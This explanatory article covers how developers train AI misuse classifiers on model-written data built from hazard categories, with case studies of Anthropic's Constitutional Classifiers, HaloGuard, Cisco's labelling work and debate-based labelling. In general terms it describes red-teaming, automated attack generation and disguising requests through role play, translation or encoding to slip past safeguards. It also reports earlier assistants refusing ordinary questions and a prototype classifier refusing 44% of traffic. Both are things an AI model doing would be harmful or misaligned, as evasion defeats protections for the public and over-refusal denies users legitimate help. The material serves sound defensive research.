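# Synthetic training data for AI misuse classifiers, generated from written hazard categories

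## What is a misuse classifier, and why is its training data written by a model?

A misuse classifier is a model that reads a request to an AI system, or the system's answer, and decides whether it asks for or gives help with a prohibited harm. Developers of large language models run these classifiers alongside their products, partly to stop people from getting help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A classifier learns from examples labelled "prohibited" or "permitted". Developers have very few real examples involving weapons, so a language model writes much of the training set, working from a written list of what the classifier should block and what it should allow. These model-written examples are called synthetic data.

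### Where the classifiers sit

An input classifier checks the user's request, and an output classifier checks the answer as it appears from the guarded model, the language model that the classifiers protect. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a pair they built at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Both classifiers are language models with extra training for this one task. The input classifier gives a single verdict on the whole request. The output classifier has the harder job, because users see the answer word by word and the developer does not want to hold it back until it is complete. After every token (a word or a piece of one), the output classifier estimates from the text so far how likely the full answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a set limit, the system cuts the answer off.

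Checking requests and answers separately can miss harmful exchanges, because some answers look harmless without the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the request. Their final system first screens all traffic with a check on the guarded model's internal activations, which takes very little compute, and sends only suspicious exchanges to the more compute-intensive classifier. Anthropic puts the extra computation at roughly 1%, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system. Cunningham and colleagues still trained the exchange classifier on synthetic examples, using the 2025 method.

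A developer can also train the guarded model itself to refuse, as Anthropic also does, but refusal training changes the same model that has to be useful. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reported that an earlier Anthropic assistant often refused controversial questions, and that after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. A classifier leaves the guarded model unchanged, and developers can retrain the classifier or adjust its strictness on its own schedule. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on an open-weight input classifier from the company Astroware AI, gives this as the practical case for separate guards.

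Sharma and colleagues measured how much each layer of protection adds. They tested several configurations on a random sample of prompts from their red-teaming programme (organised attempts by testers to make the safeguard fail). A helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones, gave a harmful answer to about 16% of the prompts. Refusal training lowered that to about 14%, an input classifier to 2%, and both classifiers together to 0.5%. The starting rate was low probably because the testers had reworded many questions so heavily that even an unprotected model gave little harmful detail, which left refusal training less to remove. In a second test, which used attack prompts generated by Anthropic, 86% got past the refusal-trained model and 4.4% got past the same model with classifiers. Adding classifiers reduced harmful answers in both tests, though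 Anthropic designed and ran both.

### Recall, false positives and the threshold

A classifier gives each text a score, for example between 0 and 1, and the system blocks texts that score above a decision threshold chosen by the developer. At a given threshold, recall (also called the true-positive rate) is the share of prohibited examples that the classifier catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of permitted examples that it blocks.

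Suppose a library runs a chatbot that must never give away the ending of a detective novel. Out of 10,000 requests, 20 ask for an ending and 9,980 ask for something harmless, such as the author's name or the year of publication. One and the same classifier could then give these (invented) results:

| Threshold | Endings caught (of 20) | Harmless requests blocked (of 9,980) | Recall | False-positive rate |
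|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 19 | 499 | 95% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 50 | 80% | 0.5% |
| 0.9 | 12 | 5 | 60% | 0.05% |

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a better classifier. The example also shows why developers work to lower the false-positive rate by even tenths of a percent. At the middle setting the rate looks small, yet 50 of the 66 blocked requests are innocent, because innocent requests are so much more common than harmful ones.

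Real systems have fallen at very different points on this scale. Sharma and colleagues tuned their first prototype for robustness, and it refused about 44% of traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai service, too high a rate to deploy. For the next version, they chose the thresholds that caught the most attack prompts in a set while keeping false positives under fixed caps. One cap allowed at most 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. In a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, that version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system flags 0.05% of production traffic.

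A developer can easily count refusals on live traffic, but recall, the share of prohibited requests that the classifier catches, is harder to measure because nothing identifies the requests it misses. To measure recall and to train the classifier, the developer needs texts already known to be prohibited.

### Why real examples are scarce

A developer can look for examples of misuse in its own traffic, but they are rare. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes this search for OpenAI's moderation classifier, which covers sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. Among the sampled user prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats. At that rate, someone would have to read almost six million prompts to find a thousand hateful threats. The team also used active learning, in which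 the current classifier picks out the prompts most worth labelling. This raised the share of hateful threats in the labelled samples from 0.03% to 0.67%, which is still only about 1 in 150.

OpenAI had no CBRN category, but requests about weapons of mass destruction are presumably rarer than threats. Anthropic calls nuclear conversations "rare but high-stakes" without giving a rate. Examples are scarce even in a dataset of deliberate attempts to bait a model into harmful answers. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, started from such a dataset, which Anthropic had collected from crowdworkers, to build Meta's classifier. Of the 13,997 prompt-and-response pairs they labelled, 166 prompts and 222 responses fell under illegal weapons, a category that also includes guns and explosives.

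User traffic is awkward to build a training set from because it contains private data. Markov and colleagues masked personal information before labelling and, for privacy and legal reasons, could not share the test set that contained production traffic. Sharma and colleagues used no production data in their pool of harmless training examples, which outside contractors supplied. They did measure refusal rates on real conversations, so privacy does not rule out every use of traffic.

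Some examples also need expert labellers. Most people can recognise a threat, but far fewer can judge whether a paragraph of technical chemistry would help someone build a weapon, and some of those experts work under secrecy rules. Published evidence on this point is thin. The best example is a classifier for nuclear conversations that Anthropic announced in August 2025 with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. The agency could not share classified knowledge, and the company had to protect its users' conversations. After a year of testing Claude models in a secure environment, NNSA staff drew up a list of risk indicators at a classification level that let them share it. Anthropic built the classifier from the list and generated hundreds of test prompts, and the NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched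 the intended labels. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, a company spokesperson gave privacy as the reason for generating the prompts. Anthropic describes them as test cases, but Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the company also used them for training.

Even if plenty of specialists were willing to write the training data, a last obstacle would remain, because their correct answers would contain the information the classifier is meant to keep from spreading.

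### From moderation filters to classifier constitutions

Researchers first used synthetic data in this work to fill gaps in real data. Markov and colleagues, who posted their paper in August 2022 and published it at a 2023 conference, relied mainly on real traffic but had no public data to start from for some categories. They wrote prompt templates with slots for the narrator, the kind of text and the level of writing, filled the slots at random, and had OpenAI's GPT-3 write the examples. Later they used generated text again to add examples to categories that stayed rare after several rounds of active learning.

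In December 2022, Bai and colleagues reported training an assistant with about ten principles in plain language, which they called a constitution. The model criticised and revised its own answers using a principle, and a model then judged which of two answers fitted a principle better. People still supplied the labels for helpfulness but none for harmfulness, whereas earlier methods had typically used tens of thousands of human labels. Developers could change the objective by rewriting the principles, without collecting new human labels. The method trained the assistant itself and did not involve a separate classifier.

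Llama Guard followed in December 2023. Its hazard taxonomy (a written, usually hierarchical list of kinds of harmful content) has six categories. Inan and colleagues separated the taxonomy from the guidelines that specify what is and isn't allowed in each category. They also treated classifying requests and classifying responses as separate tasks, since users mostly ask for information and models mostly provide it. Their classifier takes the categories as part of its input, so another developer can swap in a different list. An in-house team of experts labelled the data by hand.

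For Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, from January 2025, Sharma and colleagues listed prohibited and permitted categories and had a helpful-only model generate requests and answers across both. This kind of list is a classifier constitution, meaning a hazard taxonomy that also includes permitted categories and is used to generate training data. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), presents the method as related to Constitutional AI.

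A classifier constitution lists the kinds of content to block and the kinds to allow, and Anthropic uses it to train the models that check Claude's conversations. It is much narrower than Anthropic's better-known constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the company's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour, and Anthropic says it wrote that document primarily for Claude. The two are easy to confuse because both are called constitutions and because Claude uses *Claude's Constitution* to produce synthetic training data too.

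### What generation solves, and what it brings in

When a model writes the examples, a developer can generate as many as it wants for every category, even if real examples are rare or no user has yet asked about the hazard. When Sharma and colleagues noticed weaknesses during development, they could adapt the classifiers quickly, without collecting data by hand. No user's conversations have to enter the training set. Specialists can spend their time on a list of categories instead of thousands of examples, and the list can be general enough for organisations to share, as the NNSA's was. Synthetic data reduces the problem of dangerous documents less than the others. Experts don't have to write the harmful answers, but a helpful-only model does, so the finished training set is still sensitive, which is one reason developers keep it private.

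Synthetic examples can be no better than the written categories and the model that generates them. The model writes no examples for a hazard that is missing from the list. If it understands a hazard poorly, its examples may look right to a layperson but leave out what a specialist would ask.

In early work at OpenAI, adding generated text to the training data made a classifier worse. Markov and colleagues generated twice as many examples as they had labelled by hand, and counted an example as harmful if its prompt had asked for harmful text. They suspected that noisy labels do the most damage when a large, clean dataset already exists, so the finding may not apply to CBRN, where developers have little data other than what they generate.

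They also compared generated examples with real ones. They scored classifiers on production traffic by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance across all thresholds and has a maximum of 1. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are prohibited. With about 90,000 public examples, the score for hate was 0.417. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised it to 0.551, and then adding 60,000 labelled examples from production raised it to 0.843. For self-harm, the three scores were 0.063, 0.086 and 0.621. The team had built the synthetic set to correct a bias in the hate labels, so its small effect on self-harm is unsurprising, and a test on production traffic favours training on production traffic. Even so, the size of the last gain suggests that real requests contained a good deal that the other sources lacked.

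*HaloGuard 1.0* names a likely cause. Prompts that a model writes freely tend to be clean and uniform in style, unlike real traffic, and a classifier tested on more of the same will seem more accurate than it is. The nuclear classifier showed this problem mildly. On synthetic tests, it caught 94.8% of the weapons queries with no false positives. On live traffic, it flagged harmless conversations about nuclear weapons prompted by events in the Middle East, and a second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, was needed to identify them as harmless. Anthropic judged that the classifier still worked well, but gave no recall figure for live traffic. It concluded that real conversations often fall into grey areas that are hard to capture in synthetic data.

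## What do the written hazard categories contain?

A hazard taxonomy can be little more than a list of topics. Llama Guard 3, a later version of Meta's classifier, checks requests against 14 categories, including violent crime, defamation and elections, according to *SkillShield* (2026), a paper on security policies for coding agents. Such a list is enough for sorting existing texts, but a model that writes new examples needs more detail, because almost every topic includes requests that the developer wants to answer. Cybersecurity, for instance, covers defending a network as well as breaking into one.

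The main criticism of earlier classifiers in *HaloGuard 1.0* is that a taxonomy labels data but does not specify where the boundary lies. For the library chatbot that must not give away the ending of a detective novel, "endings of detective novels" names the topic, but a specification must also state whether the chatbot may tell a reader that the book ends happily, that the detective returns in a sequel, or that the reader's own guess is wrong. A classifier constitution includes such rulings in the list used to generate the examples.

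### Anthropic's chemical-weapons constitution

Anthropic has published one weapons constitution, in an appendix to the 2025 paper by Sharma and colleagues. It covers only chemical weapons, and the team used it for the improved classifiers that they tested automatically. The team trained the earlier prototype, which outside testers attacked for thousands of hours, on a different constitution about weapons of mass destruction. The published constitution is therefore a good guide to the form of such lists, but not to the categories used for the prototype.

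The prohibited side is short. It relies on Schedules 1 and 2 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which are public lists of controlled substances, rather than its own definition of a dangerous chemical. This gives the generating model a definite list of which substances count. The entries follow the broad stages of a weapons effort, from obtaining materials to delivery. A separate group covers evading legal and commercial controls and applies to more substances than the rest. Each entry names an activity in a few words and gives no technical content, so the generating model has to supply all of it.

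The permitted side is several times longer and has three lists. The first, with about 40 entries, covers harmless chemistry: school lessons, cooking, cosmetics, industrial processes, and laboratory safety. One entry permits very general information about chemical weapons. It does the most to separate general from specific content within the topic, but it doesn't define "general", so the cutoff depends on the generating model.

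The second list, harmful non-chemistry, contains crimes such as fraud, forgery and hacking. The constitution treats them as permitted because Sharma and colleagues trained this classifier to stop only one hazard. Other safeguards have to deal with these crimes, and a classifier that reacted to anything sinister would be harder to tune for that hazard.

The third list holds harmless subjects outside chemistry, from gardening to game theory. A few entries seem to reuse a phrase from the prohibited categories in a harmless context, such as developing a release system for a computer program. Sharma and colleagues don't explain these entries, but they are probably meant to stop the classifier from reacting to the phrase alone.

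They give the permitted categories so much space because, in their experience, clear and comprehensive ones lower the false-positive rate. In preliminary experiments, they looked for harmless subjects that one version of the classifier refused too often, added those subjects as new permitted categories and retrained the classifier. They recommend revising the categories regularly in this way, but note that controlled experiments do not support all of their practical advice.

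The permitted lists also don't have to cover what every legitimate specialist needs, because Anthropic lets some users work with models whose output the classifiers don't restrict. The rules for everyone else can therefore be stricter than a working chemist would like.

### HaloGuard's category schema

HaloGuard covers many more topics. Its developer, Astroware AI, wrote 46 "constitutions", each a single file on one policy area. Twenty-nine cover harmful areas, and 17 cover ordinary subjects such as programming, health or the news. Chemical and biological weapons each have their own file, while radiological and nuclear weapons share one. The files contain 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories in total, and the pipeline generates its examples subcategory by subcategory. For comparison, *SingGuard* (2026), which describes a classifier for text and images, reports 27 categories and a little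 over 80 risk types.

Every harmful file has a risk tier. In the "critical" tier, which includes CBRN, the permitted area around the hazard is narrow. Violence, offensive cyber and weapons are "high", with a meaningful permitted area, and drugs and fraud are "moderate", with a broad one. The fourth tier, "sensitive", covers subjects such as hate speech and self-harm support, where the right label depends on context and false positives are a serious risk. The tier affects how the team composes the training data, but the finished classifier never outputs it. A second setting records whether the file must account for figurative language. It is on for violence, because people use phrases such as "killing it" in the market. It is off for CBRN, even though newspapers use "the nuclear option" figuratively.

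The more unusual fields belong to the subcategories. One lists the vocabulary that harmful requests share with legitimate ones. Another lists likely confusions, meaning the specific legitimate uses that a classifier would most easily mistake for the harmful one. Three axes then describe the forms a request can take: how the user frames it, how much depth they want, and in what format. An entry for the library chatbot might look like this (the content is invented, and the values on the axes are HaloGuard's):

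| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy | Giving away the solution of a detective novel |
| Risk tier | High |
| Subcategory | Asking who committed the crime |
| Shared vocabulary | "murderer", "motive", "last chapter" |
| Likely confusions | A student comparing how two novelists plant clues; a parent asking whether the book is too violent for a ten-year-old |
| Interaction | Direct request, role play, hypothetical |
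| Depth | Overview, step by step, technical detail |
| Format | Prose, list, question and answer |

Three values on each of three axes make a grid of 27 combinations for this one subcategory, and the developers can count which cells have too few examples. Some subcategories get a smaller grid. In the violence file that *HaloGuard 1.0* prints as a sample, a harmful subcategory has all 27 cells, while a permitted one about business idioms has two. (The text describes three axes, but the caption of its main diagram counts seven.)

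The permitted side of each file has its own categories, which mirror the harmful ones, and the list of likely confusions links the two. HaloGuard therefore specifies which harmless subjects are closest to which prohibited ones, whereas Anthropic's printed constitution puts harmless chemistry in one long list and leaves the generating model to work out the matches.

Astroware uses the 2,940 subcategories as labels for building the data, then merges them into 75 labels for training. An application that uses the classifier receives only a verdict of safe or unsafe and the most likely category. In the printed sample, each subcategory's description is a sentence or two long.

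### Longer definitions and consistent labels

Cisco's AI security group instead tried using few categories, with a very long definition for each. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) observe that most deployed taxonomies define a category in one or two sentences, so every person or model applying the definition fills the gaps with their own assumptions.

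Berlin and Swanda's company, Cisco, had a public description of harassment, a workbook of its human reviewers' rulings, and a prompt in the code. The three contradicted one another, for example on whether criticism of a public figure's professional performance counts as harassment. Berlin and Swanda merged them into one document of more than 300 lines. Its ten parts include a definition, required elements that the reader checks in a fixed order, rulings on neighbouring categories, worked examples with reasons, and edge cases that have already been decided. The document also has separate labels for what the user is trying to do and what appears in the conversation. A request for an abusive message that the model refuses has harmful intent but no harmful content, while an innocent request for a summary of an abusive forum thread involves harmful content without harmful intent.

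In one test, people and models labelled 392 conversations from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful test requests, using the same full documents. Berlin and Swanda counted how often three people failed to agree on the user's intent, and how often three leading models did:

| Category | Three people not unanimous (per 1,000) | Three models not unanimous (per 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
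| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |

The models agreed more often in all three categories, but the large gap for non-violent crime may come mostly from one rule in the document, which lists piracy as a crime. Three of the four annotators did not flag a request for how to download a copyrighted film for free, and Berlin and Swanda count 100 similar cases. The human disagreements in the bottom row amount to about 118 conversations, so the piracy rule could account for most of them. Even if it does, the result supports their explanation that people given a very long document fall back on intuition.

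The other test addresses the length of definitions more directly. Six models labelled real conversations from WildChat twice, once with a one-paragraph definition and once with the full document, and Berlin and Swanda measured how often the other five disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6. For one model's labels of harassing intent, disagreement fell from 22.9 to 0.4 per 1,000 conversations. This is the 57-fold reduction reported in the paper's abstract, and it is the largest of 30 comparisons. The median reduction is a little over fivefold. Disagreement fell least for hate speech, by a factor of about 1.5 in the worst case. The short definitions of hate speech already worked fairly well, because most of them name the essential element, an attack on a protected characteristic, in a sentence.

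Consistent labels can still be wrong. The first version of the harassment document excluded political criticism of public figures. Models that followed it missed 65% of the harassment in HarmBench, including 17 requests to invent defamatory stories about named politicians. A series of small corrections lowered the miss rate to 48%.

Berlin and Swanda tested no weapons category, and their method labels existing conversations instead of generating new ones. They expect smaller gains where a boundary is less subjective. For chemical weapons, the treaty schedules define which substances count, so a 300-line document would add little there. But the phrase "very general information" leaves as much to the reader's judgement as any paragraph about harassment, so detailed rulings would probably help most in deciding how specific an answer may be.

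### How fine should the categories be?

*SkillShield* defines the granularity of a policy document as the number of threat classes it contains. By that measure, HaloGuard is extremely fine-grained, while Cisco's harassment document has a granularity of one. A developer can also add detail by making more rulings within each category, and evidence that this helps does not show that adding categories helps, or vice versa. Berlin and Swanda's measurements support making more rulings. *HaloGuard 1.0* argues for more categories but does not compare a coarse and a fine version of its own list.

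The best argument for narrow categories is that language models tend to repeat the most obvious example of a broad topic. A model asked for a thousand requests about the endings of detective novels will mostly produce variations on "who did it?". Someone who also wants requests to confirm a guess, or to find out whether a favourite character survives, has to list those cases. A narrow category also makes it possible to write a close permitted counterpart, since a specific act usually has one and "cybercrime" as a whole does not.

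Finer categories should also make failures easier to locate, because a developer cannot tell from an overall score which category needs work. *Poly-Guard* (2025) is a benchmark built from the official safety policies of online platforms and other organisations. On Instagram's rules, the classifiers it tested had an average F1 score of 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. (F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1.)

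But the gap in that benchmark was visible with ordinary, fairly broad categories. Much finer categories leave too few test examples in each. HaloGuard's test set has 10,451 records, or three or four for each of its 2,940 subcategories. With four examples, a single error changes the measured accuracy by 25 percentage points. Fine labels can help developers trace an individual mistake to the part of the list that produced it, but they can't give a reliable failure rate for each subcategory without far more tests. They can also help developers decide what to revise. When the permitted examples for one file keep drifting into real instructions, Astroware takes this as a sign that the file or its generation prompt needs rewriting.

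Training data gets thin for the same reason. HaloGuard has about 470,000 English records for training and evaluation, or roughly 160 per subcategory if spread evenly. Dividing each subcategory into a full grid of 27 cells would leave about six records per cell. Astroware generates new text to reach a target number for every subcategory. It also samples the thin cells more heavily, but this only repeats existing text.

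Each line added to a specification can also conflict with another. Even with the full documents, Berlin and Swanda's three leading models disagreed 191 times on WildChat. The two researchers checked a sample by hand and found most cases truly ambiguous, with each model citing a different provision of the same document. More than 20 disagreements involved a conflict between a rule about the presence of slurs and an exception for educational use. The documents contain a setting for how readily to flag under uncertainty, but the models differed in how they interpreted "high" and "moderate". HaloGuard relies on its risk tiers and lists of likely confusions to keep boundaries consistent, but *HaloGuard 1.0* does not measure how well these work.

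A long document also requires a capable model to apply it. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest OpenAI model in the Cisco study, flagged too much in 93% of its disagreements with Opus. It matched harmful keywords and did not apply the exceptions that followed. A developer who gives a detailed constitution to a weak generating model may get examples with the same fault.

A detailed specification can itself be dangerous. Berlin and Swanda withhold their documents on harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime because these describe harmful behaviour in detail and include adversarial sample conversations. The problem is greater with weapons, since saying exactly where general chemistry becomes dangerous means writing down which details matter. Anthropic's entries only name activities, which is probably why the company could publish them.

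This evidence favours a moderate number of weapons categories, with detailed rulings on where general information becomes specific help, over thousands of briefly described ones. That judgement rests on indirect evidence, because no team has published a comparison of classifiers trained on data it generated from a coarse and a fine version of the same weapons constitution.

### Who writes the categories, and what do specialists add?

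Some classifiers take much of their category list from the law. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a system in commercial use whose seed examples come from the security company Sangfor. The system's ten harm categories follow the content rules of the jurisdiction where it runs, and they include subversion of state power and damage to the nation's reputation. *Poly-Guard* took its categories from existing platform policies. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) uses an existing open taxonomy, with 9 main dimensions and 28 categories, because a new proprietary one could introduce its own biases and inconsistencies. Each of these category lists carries over the priorities of whoever wrote the original rules or taxonomy.

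Models now do much of the drafting. In Berlin and Swanda's process, a person points out a wrong classification and gives a direction, such as "this is professional criticism, don't flag it". A model then revises the document and checks the change against the rest of the text, and the person accepts or rejects the change. Most of the suggested edits were sound, though a minority contradicted earlier rulings. Berlin and Swanda say a subject expert can run the process without help from engineers, which would suit weapons specialists. However, they have not yet evaluated the drafting tools systematically.

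Developers have said little about who writes the weapons categories. Sharma and colleagues publish their constitution without naming its author, and the clearest expert contribution to it is the treaty schedules, which diplomats and chemists drew up decades earlier. *HaloGuard 1.0* mentions no specialists behind its three CBRN files. The NNSA's nuclear risk indicators remain the best-documented case of experts supplying the list itself.

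An educated outsider could probably write the broad stages of a weapons effort. Specialists also know which legitimate work looks most like the prohibited kind, and HaloGuard's field for likely confusions is an obvious place to record this. Their knowledge of which harmless-looking questions are dangerous is harder to put in a list. In the library's case, only someone who has read the novel knows that a question about the gardener's shoes gives away the murderer. If that person adds "questions about the gardener's shoes" to the prohibited categories, the chatbot won't reveal the murderer, but anyone who reads the list will learn the secret.

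## How are the categories turned into labelled examples?

Suppose the library also forbids its chatbot from revealing borrowers' records and wants to train a classifier to enforce the rule. It divides the rule into four prohibited subcategories: what a named person has borrowed, who has borrowed a particular book, how to contact a borrower, and what a borrower owes in fines. It permits readers' questions about their own accounts, the library's privacy rules, and everything else people ask a library.

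Sharma and colleagues describe step by step how Anthropic turns such a list into a training set, though they omit some details to keep the system secure.

### Requests first, then answers

A helpful-only model writes requests for every category, both permitted and prohibited, and then writes harmful and harmless answers to each request. In the library's case, the request might be "Which books does Ruth Adler have out at the moment?" One answer lists the titles, and another explains in general terms what a loan record contains. In a pipeline like this, the label comes from the instruction, so whatever the model writes for a prohibited category counts as prohibited, and nobody has to read the texts to label them.

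Because the output classifier has to judge unfinished answers, Sharma and colleagues train it to predict the full answer's label from the text so far, at every point in the answer. For example, if an answer opens with a polite sentence about library cards and then lists what a neighbour has borrowed, it is labelled prohibited from the first word.

Even a helpful-only model sometimes refuses, so a second language model filters refusals out of the requests and answers. Without this filter, "I'm sorry, I can't share that" could enter the training set labelled as a prohibited answer. The classifier would then learn to block the refusals that the library's chatbot is supposed to give.

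### Disguises, attacks and ordinary conversation

The next step is augmentation, which gives the classifier the same content in many forms. The pipeline changes an example's language, wording or format, or applies a known way of disguising a request, and it can combine several of these changes. The new version keeps the old label because its meaning should stay the same. If a rewrite garbles a request so badly that no model could answer it, the label no longer fits. When Sharma and colleagues built a set of attack prompts for testing, they guarded against this by removing every prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model.

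Augmentation applies changes that the developers have chosen. The team also uses automated red teaming, in which a helpful-only model reads descriptions of known techniques and writes new attacks, using the prohibited requests from the first step as targets. For attacks that span many pages or several conversation turns, the model writes a template, and further model calls fill it in.

Last, the developers mix in harmless text that did not come from the constitution. For the first prototype, Sharma and colleagues used datasets from preference modelling, the training step in which a model learns which of two answers people prefer. The conversations in these datasets cover subjects that any list of permitted categories would leave out.

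Astroware's pipeline for HaloGuard has no such pool of unrelated conversation, so its ordinary examples are synthetic too. To make them more varied, the pipeline retrieves a real prompt and has the generating model imitate its length, tone and vocabulary. According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, models tend to write longer prompts than instructed, so the pipeline aims for shorter ones. Many of the real prompts come from the training portions of public safety benchmarks, and the team reports HaloGuard's results on the test portions of several of the same benchmarks. Familiarity with the benchmarks' style probably improves those results, and it would help less with prompts from a new application's users.

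### How a label goes wrong

Labels that follow from an instruction are reliable only when the model follows that instruction. The simplest failure is a refusal, which is harder to catch in some languages than in others. Astroware discovered this when a model asked to translate an example into Swahili refused in Swahili. The filter searched for English phrases, so it missed the refusal, and the pipeline stored it with a harmless label. When the same thing happens to a prohibited example, the classifier gets a refusal labelled as harmful.

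The team replaced the phrase search with a comparison of meanings. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the filter measures how similar that list is to those of 16 standard refusals in several languages. Refusals scored between 0.85 and 0.95 for similarity, genuine content scored between 0.40 and 0.61, and the pipeline drops anything above 0.72. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that refusals typically remove 5% to 20% of the harmful examples in each language, and more in languages with little training text. Models rarely refuse to translate harmless examples, so the filter lowers the share of examples labelled harmful.

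Drift is harder to detect because the text looks normal. A model asked for a permitted explanation of library privacy might illustrate it with a real borrower's loans, and the pipeline would store a disclosure as permitted. A translator can also soften a prohibited request until nothing prohibited is left, so that permitted text is labelled as prohibited. In Astroware, a second model compares each translated harmful request with the English original and rejects translations that lose the intent or the detail. In a trial with Amharic, the checker rejected 29 of 30 translations that manual review found accurate. The team turned it off for Amharic and other African languages where it could not be trusted, so harmful examples in those languages pass through fewer checks.

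Other examples are so borderline that the label is a matter of opinion. A reader might ask the library, "My mother died last month. Does she still have any books out?" One model could label this a request for another person's record, and another could label it ordinary help for a bereaved family. The generating model can produce such examples even when it follows its instructions exactly, so filtering for refusals or drift won't remove them. Someone has to decide the case and write the decision into the constitution.

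### Permitted twins

HaloGuard's main defence at the boundary is the paired counterfactual, a prohibited example with a permitted twin. The two share a topic and, where possible, their sensitive vocabulary, but differ in intent. A pair for the library might look like this:

- Prohibited: "My neighbour has a card at your library. Can you list the books she has borrowed this year?"
- Permitted: "My neighbour has a card at your library. Who is allowed to see a list of the books she has borrowed this year?"

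Both examples contain the words "neighbour", "list" and "borrowed", so the classifier can't distinguish them by these words. It has to learn that the first person wants the record and the second wants to know the rule.

A good twin asks for something different from the harmful request. If the permitted version were "I'm a historian. Can you list the books my neighbour has borrowed this year?", answering it truthfully would still reveal her loans, and the classifier would learn that a respectable excuse makes a disclosure acceptable. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a rule against this mistake, which instructs the generating model to reject a harmful request that has merely been framed as fiction or history or put in the past tense, because the pipeline would otherwise store it under the wrong label.

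Each twin covers the topic from one of nine legitimate angles, including law, history, statistics and journalism. Its specification lists four to six real laws, cases, agencies, datasets or events and ends with an instruction to give no operational detail. Because models invent references, the team checked the references with a search tool and corrected about 3% of them. The build stops if any harmful subcategory has no twin.

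The one-to-one rule applies to subcategories, and most individual records have no partner. Astroware assembled the data from a pool of at least 623,000 records, of which about 231,000 belong to a pair. The finished set of 1.26 million records contains more permitted texts close to a particular hazard (47.9%) than harmful texts (35.0%), and the remaining 17.2% cover ordinary subjects.

Astroware applies the same disguises, such as role play, to both prohibited and permitted requests. If only prohibited requests were written as role play, the classifier could score well by blocking all role play. The team originally translated only the harmful examples, and the classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It rated a Chinese sentence about the nice weather as almost certainly harmful. The pipeline now translates each harmful request together with its harmless counterpart.

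The generated examples go through six quality checks. The pipeline removes refusals and empty or malformed texts, checks that each label matches the content and category, and rejects or rewrites permitted examples that contain usable instructions. A judge model compares examples with the constitution and rewrites those that have drifted from it, so that difficult examples stay in the data. The judge skips batches that contain encoded text because it can't decode the text. Finally, a model tries to justify each label, and the pipeline flags any example where it fails.

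### A debate over each label

HaloGuard uses a single judge, whereas *BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, April 2026), developed at the company Plurai, proposes having several models debate each example. The method starts from a description of a rule and a few unlabelled examples. A model identifies the dimensions along which cases can vary and lists possible values for each. The pipeline then picks a value and a label at random and prompts for an example close to the boundary, with a reason for the label.

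The debate has two judges and an advocate that always defends the intended label. The judges give their own verdicts, read the arguments and vote again, for at most two rounds. If both judges accept the label in the same round, the example enters the training set. Otherwise, the generating model rewrites the example in response to their objections. The pipeline discards the example after a fixed number of failed attempts.

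One case involves a rule about customers who send the same message three times. The pipeline had to generate a conversation that came close to repetition but did not count as repetition. The generated customer asked whether adding selections to a combined bet raises the payout, then whether adding them lowers it, and then whether removing them lowers it. The judges disagreed in the first round and swapped sides in the second. The generating model then replaced one of the questions with one about cashing out a bet early, and the new version passed. Its label is much clearer, but the example is also easier. Debate may therefore gain some of its accuracy by moving examples away from the boundary.

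Mazza and Levi tested the effect by training classifiers on examples that had gone through different checks:

| Check on the examples | Accuracy on human-curated tests | Accuracy on synthetic tests |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 85% | 99% |
| No check | 58% | 65% |
| One model revises its own examples | 53% | 65% |

The test sets had roughly equal numbers of each label, so guessing would score about 50%, and the classifiers trained without debate did little better. The five-point difference between the lower two rows could be due to chance, because none of the human-curated sets had more than 200 examples. But the gain from debate is far too large to be chance. It probably depends on the method's focus on borderline cases, where first drafts are most likely to have the wrong label. A pipeline that mostly generates clear cases would have fewer errors to correct.

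In these experiments, the generating model and the judges were all GPT-5-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. One copy of a model can catch another's slips, such as repetition, but is much less likely to catch errors caused by gaps in the model's knowledge. The tests covered customer service, research plans and health advice, which general models handle well, so the result may not apply to specialised hazards.

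### Many writers or many situations

The generating model's tendencies also limit the variety of the examples, and two projects from 2026 deal with this in different ways. Both concern agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser.

*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), from a security laboratory at the Chinese company Ant Group, uses 74 open models to write examples. Its taxonomy has 185 risk variants, 160 for requests and 25 for answers. Each model gets one prompt per variant, containing the variant's definition, which makes 11,840 prompts for requests and 1,850 for answers. Each prompt asks for pairs of a risky text and a harmless one with similar wording. In a second round, the pipeline shows the models risky texts from the first and has them write more. It keeps about 1,000 examples per variant and balances them across the 74 models, so that the most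 productive model's style doesn't dominate the dataset.

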